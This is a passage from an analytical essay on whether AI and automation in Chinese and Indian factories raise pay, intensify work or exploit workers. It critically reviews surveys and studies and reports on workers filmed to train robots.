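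Workers who no longer carry heavy parts may call their job less labour-intensive even if the robot now sets the pace and they have fewer pauses. Nearly two-thirds reported no change in pay. The pay figures are hard to interpret without a comparison with similar workers in departments that had not automated, because wages in the region were rising anyway.

The sample was not random, and a government bureau distributed the questionnaires. Wu and Sun argue that the bureau had more reason to exaggerate harm than to hide it, though workers might still have been careful about what they said. Like the OECD, they did not survey people who had lost their jobs. They considered this a small problem because growing demand and labour shortages made technology unlikely to leave people permanently unemployed. Only 2% of respondents said they had been laid off or reassigned because of technology in the past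 two years, but this figure also leaves out most people who had been laid off.

The timing of the research also matters. The Star's *Rise of the machines in China* (2025) dates it to just before the Covid-19 pandemic, when about 90% of the surveyed firms reported labour shortages. One company lost 50% to 60% of its production workers every year, and migrant workers often told Wu and Sun that they could easily find another job that was no worse.

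If workers readily leave for slightly better pay, a firm can't keep wages far below their marginal product. Guangdong's factories may therefore have exploited workers less in the standard sense than a town's only large employer would, even if their Marxian rate of exploitation was high. High turnover doesn't prove this, because people may leave out of exhaustion rather than for higher pay. The conclusion also depends on jobs remaining plentiful.

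### Whether pay kept up with productivity

Luethje, Li and Bormann conclude in *Who earns the gains from automation?* that wages in Guangdong's manufacturing sector did not keep up with productivity. Using information from the provincial trade union, they report that labour productivity in six metal and electronics industries grew nearly fourfold between 2011 and 2019, while average pay grew 2.5 to 3 times.

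This is doubtful given their own figures from the province's statistical yearbook, which show productivity rising by only 45.5% in car manufacturing and 101.7% in computers and communications equipment, two of the six industries. If pay in these industries grew at least 2.5 times, it grew faster than productivity. The report does not explain the difference.

Even consistent figures would not measure exploitation, because Luethje and colleagues define productivity as revenue per worker. Suppose a factory earns $1,000 per worker and spends $600 of that on parts. If it starts buying more finished parts and selling a more expensive product, revenue per worker might rise to $1,500 and spending on parts to $1,100. Revenue per worker has grown by 50%, but the amount left for pay, equipment and profit is still $400 per worker.

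Their descriptions of individual companies are more convincing. One appliance maker cut its air-conditioning production workforce from 50,000 in 2011 to 16,000 in 2018, left the remaining assemblers with highly deskilled work and usually offered no retraining to those it replaced. Another automated similarly but trained assemblers to supervise complex equipment and linked pay to detailed job grades. Workers there could rise from unskilled assembly to recognised skilled status. The two companies made similar products in the same province, so automation did not force either outcome.

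Upskilling doesn't guarantee higher pay either. Luethje and colleagues cite a 2019 study of car suppliers in which the remaining workers took on more tasks and needed more skills, mostly without a raise. The suppliers did not link wages to qualifications, so workers had no automatic claim to higher pay for new skills. At an office-chair factory in Guangzhou, by contrast, robot operators received an extra allowance although researchers thought the job needed no more skill.

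### Jobs without training and overtime

*The Perception of Labor Control and Employee Overtime Behavior in China* (Dong, Wang and Zhao, 2025) connects low-skilled work to long hours. The study used a 2016 national survey of 5,263 non-agricultural employees aged 18 to 64 and did not measure AI.

Dong and colleagues classed a job as deskilled if the employee said that doing it well required no special training. This includes many jobs that never required such training, so it doesn't measure a fall in skill. They scored autonomy from 3 to 9 by asking how far employees decided their own tasks, schedule and workload. They counted weekly hours above 44 as overtime.

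After adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics, they found that people in untrained jobs worked 1.34 more hours of overtime a week. They attributed less than five minutes of that difference (0.076 hours, or 5.7%) to lower autonomy. By comparison, employees whose employer provided food and lodging worked 3.5 more hours of overtime than others.

The indirect effect is small and barely distinguishable from zero, and its direction is uncertain. The text reports that autonomy was 0.12 points lower in untrained jobs, but the results table shows the figure as positive. If the table is right, people in these jobs had more autonomy, and the proposed explanation fails.

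A one-time survey can't show that a lack of training causes overtime. Workers who badly need money may choose factories with plenty of overtime, and those factories may also offer mostly simple jobs. Long hours might also make people feel that they have little control. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same workers as the skill requirements of their jobs changed.

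The study is even weaker as evidence about factories. Dong and colleagues don't report how many of the 5,263 employees worked in manufacturing, and they acknowledge that they did not examine differences between industries or occupations, so an untrained shop assistant and an untrained machine operator count equally. The study provides evidence of a modest association between simple jobs and long hours in China in 2016, but almost none about AI in factories.

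Research on AI and work intensity in other countries has similar limitations. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards of artificial intelligence* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 216 sources from all sectors and found that 99 discussed stress, fatigue or intensified work. Only 52 of those 99 were primary research. Most of the primary studies in the review were cross-sectional, and the reviewers left out papers that dealt only with benefits to workers. They state that their counts reflect how much has been written about a hazard, not how serious it is. The OECD's survey is more direct evidence. Most AI users in manufacturing reported a faster pace, but the survey didn't measure effort.

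### Payment for the know-how that trains robots

Factory workers can also create value for an AI company while doing their ordinary jobs. In India, firms have been filming workers' hands with head-mounted cameras so developers can train robots to copy the movements. Thousands of factory workers have made such recordings, which are sold to AI companies, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026).

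One of them is Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in the southern city of Karur. She told NPR for *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) that she had been asked to wear a camera three times and that nobody had explained why. She learned the purpose from the reporter. She earns $90 a month working six days a week from about 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., or roughly 38 cents an hour including breaks.

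At a garment factory near Delhi, personnel staff told tailors that the cameras they wore would show clients the quality of their work, which would bring more orders and pay rises. The tailors suspected the real reason was AI. *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (The India Forum, 2026) describes how they opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found they had been recording voices as well as hands. One tailor said he would rather not wear the camera if it was for training a robot.

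A Guardian investigation, summarised in GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, found that the factories received money for taking part. Many workers did not fully understand how companies would use the recordings or that the recordings could be sold, the investigation found.

People outside factories have been paid for similar footage. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) reports that a woman in Chennai received 250 rupees (under $3) an hour for recording her housework. Kava (2026) reports in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* that a US staffing company paid vendors to film their work. The Chennai rate is about seven times what Kirubakaran earns per hour for packing. The two payments are for different things, but the comparison shows that recordings of ordinary manual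 work have a market price.

The wage was set for packing aprons, and the recording is a second product that may eventually reduce demand for packers. An employer could still argue that it already pays for the worker's time and that wearing a camera takes no extra effort. If a factory earned an extra $50 per shift from a worker's recordings and left pay at $200, the Marxian rate in the earlier example would rise from 100% to 125%, even though the worker packed no faster. Neither definition of exploitation covers the lack of informed consent, which is a separate and perhaps stronger objection.

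These reports are good evidence of how particular factories treated workers, but not of how common the practice is or whether the robots will work well enough to replace anyone. They also concern filmed movements, whereas inspectors who label defects and operators who explain their settings supply judgment. That judgment is harder to price, and a model may keep using it after the workers leave. The Italian gearbox-ring supplier, which paid workers for ideas it adopted, is one precedent for rewarding such contributions. A plant could similarly pay a bonus for each set of labels or a share of what the system saves.

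### Data that would separate exploitation from productivity growth

Researchers would need records from before and after a plant installed AI to tell apart the cases in the inspector example. They could measure the gain as value added per hour worked, to avoid confusing it with longer shifts or more expensive parts. They could then use cycle times, pauses and unpaid hours to work out how much of the gain came from extra effort, and subtract the cost of the AI system to find how much was left to share.

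A study would need pay records that cover bonuses, allowances and agency workers. At the car-seat factory, a study of permanent employees' basic wages would have missed the smaller allowance and the workers on 13 yuan an hour. The study would also have to track people who left, and record newcomers' pay separately, since the Austrian steel-rod plant kept existing workers' wages the same but paid recruits less.

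If a plant introduced the system on some lines several months before others, researchers could compare the two groups and rule out a general rise in wages or orders as the cause of any change. If scrap fell on the first lines while cycle times, breaks and hours stayed the same, the gain would be ordinary productivity growth, even if the owner kept all of it and the Marxian rate of exploitation rose. If the gain came from shorter breaks with no increase in hourly pay, workers would be giving more effort for the same money.

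Measuring exploitation in the standard sense would also require data from other employers. Researchers could study how many workers leave when one plant's pay falls slightly below that of nearby plants, and whether fewer leave after AI makes their skills less useful elsewhere. If fewer leave, the plant could hold pay further below workers' marginal product without making anyone work faster.
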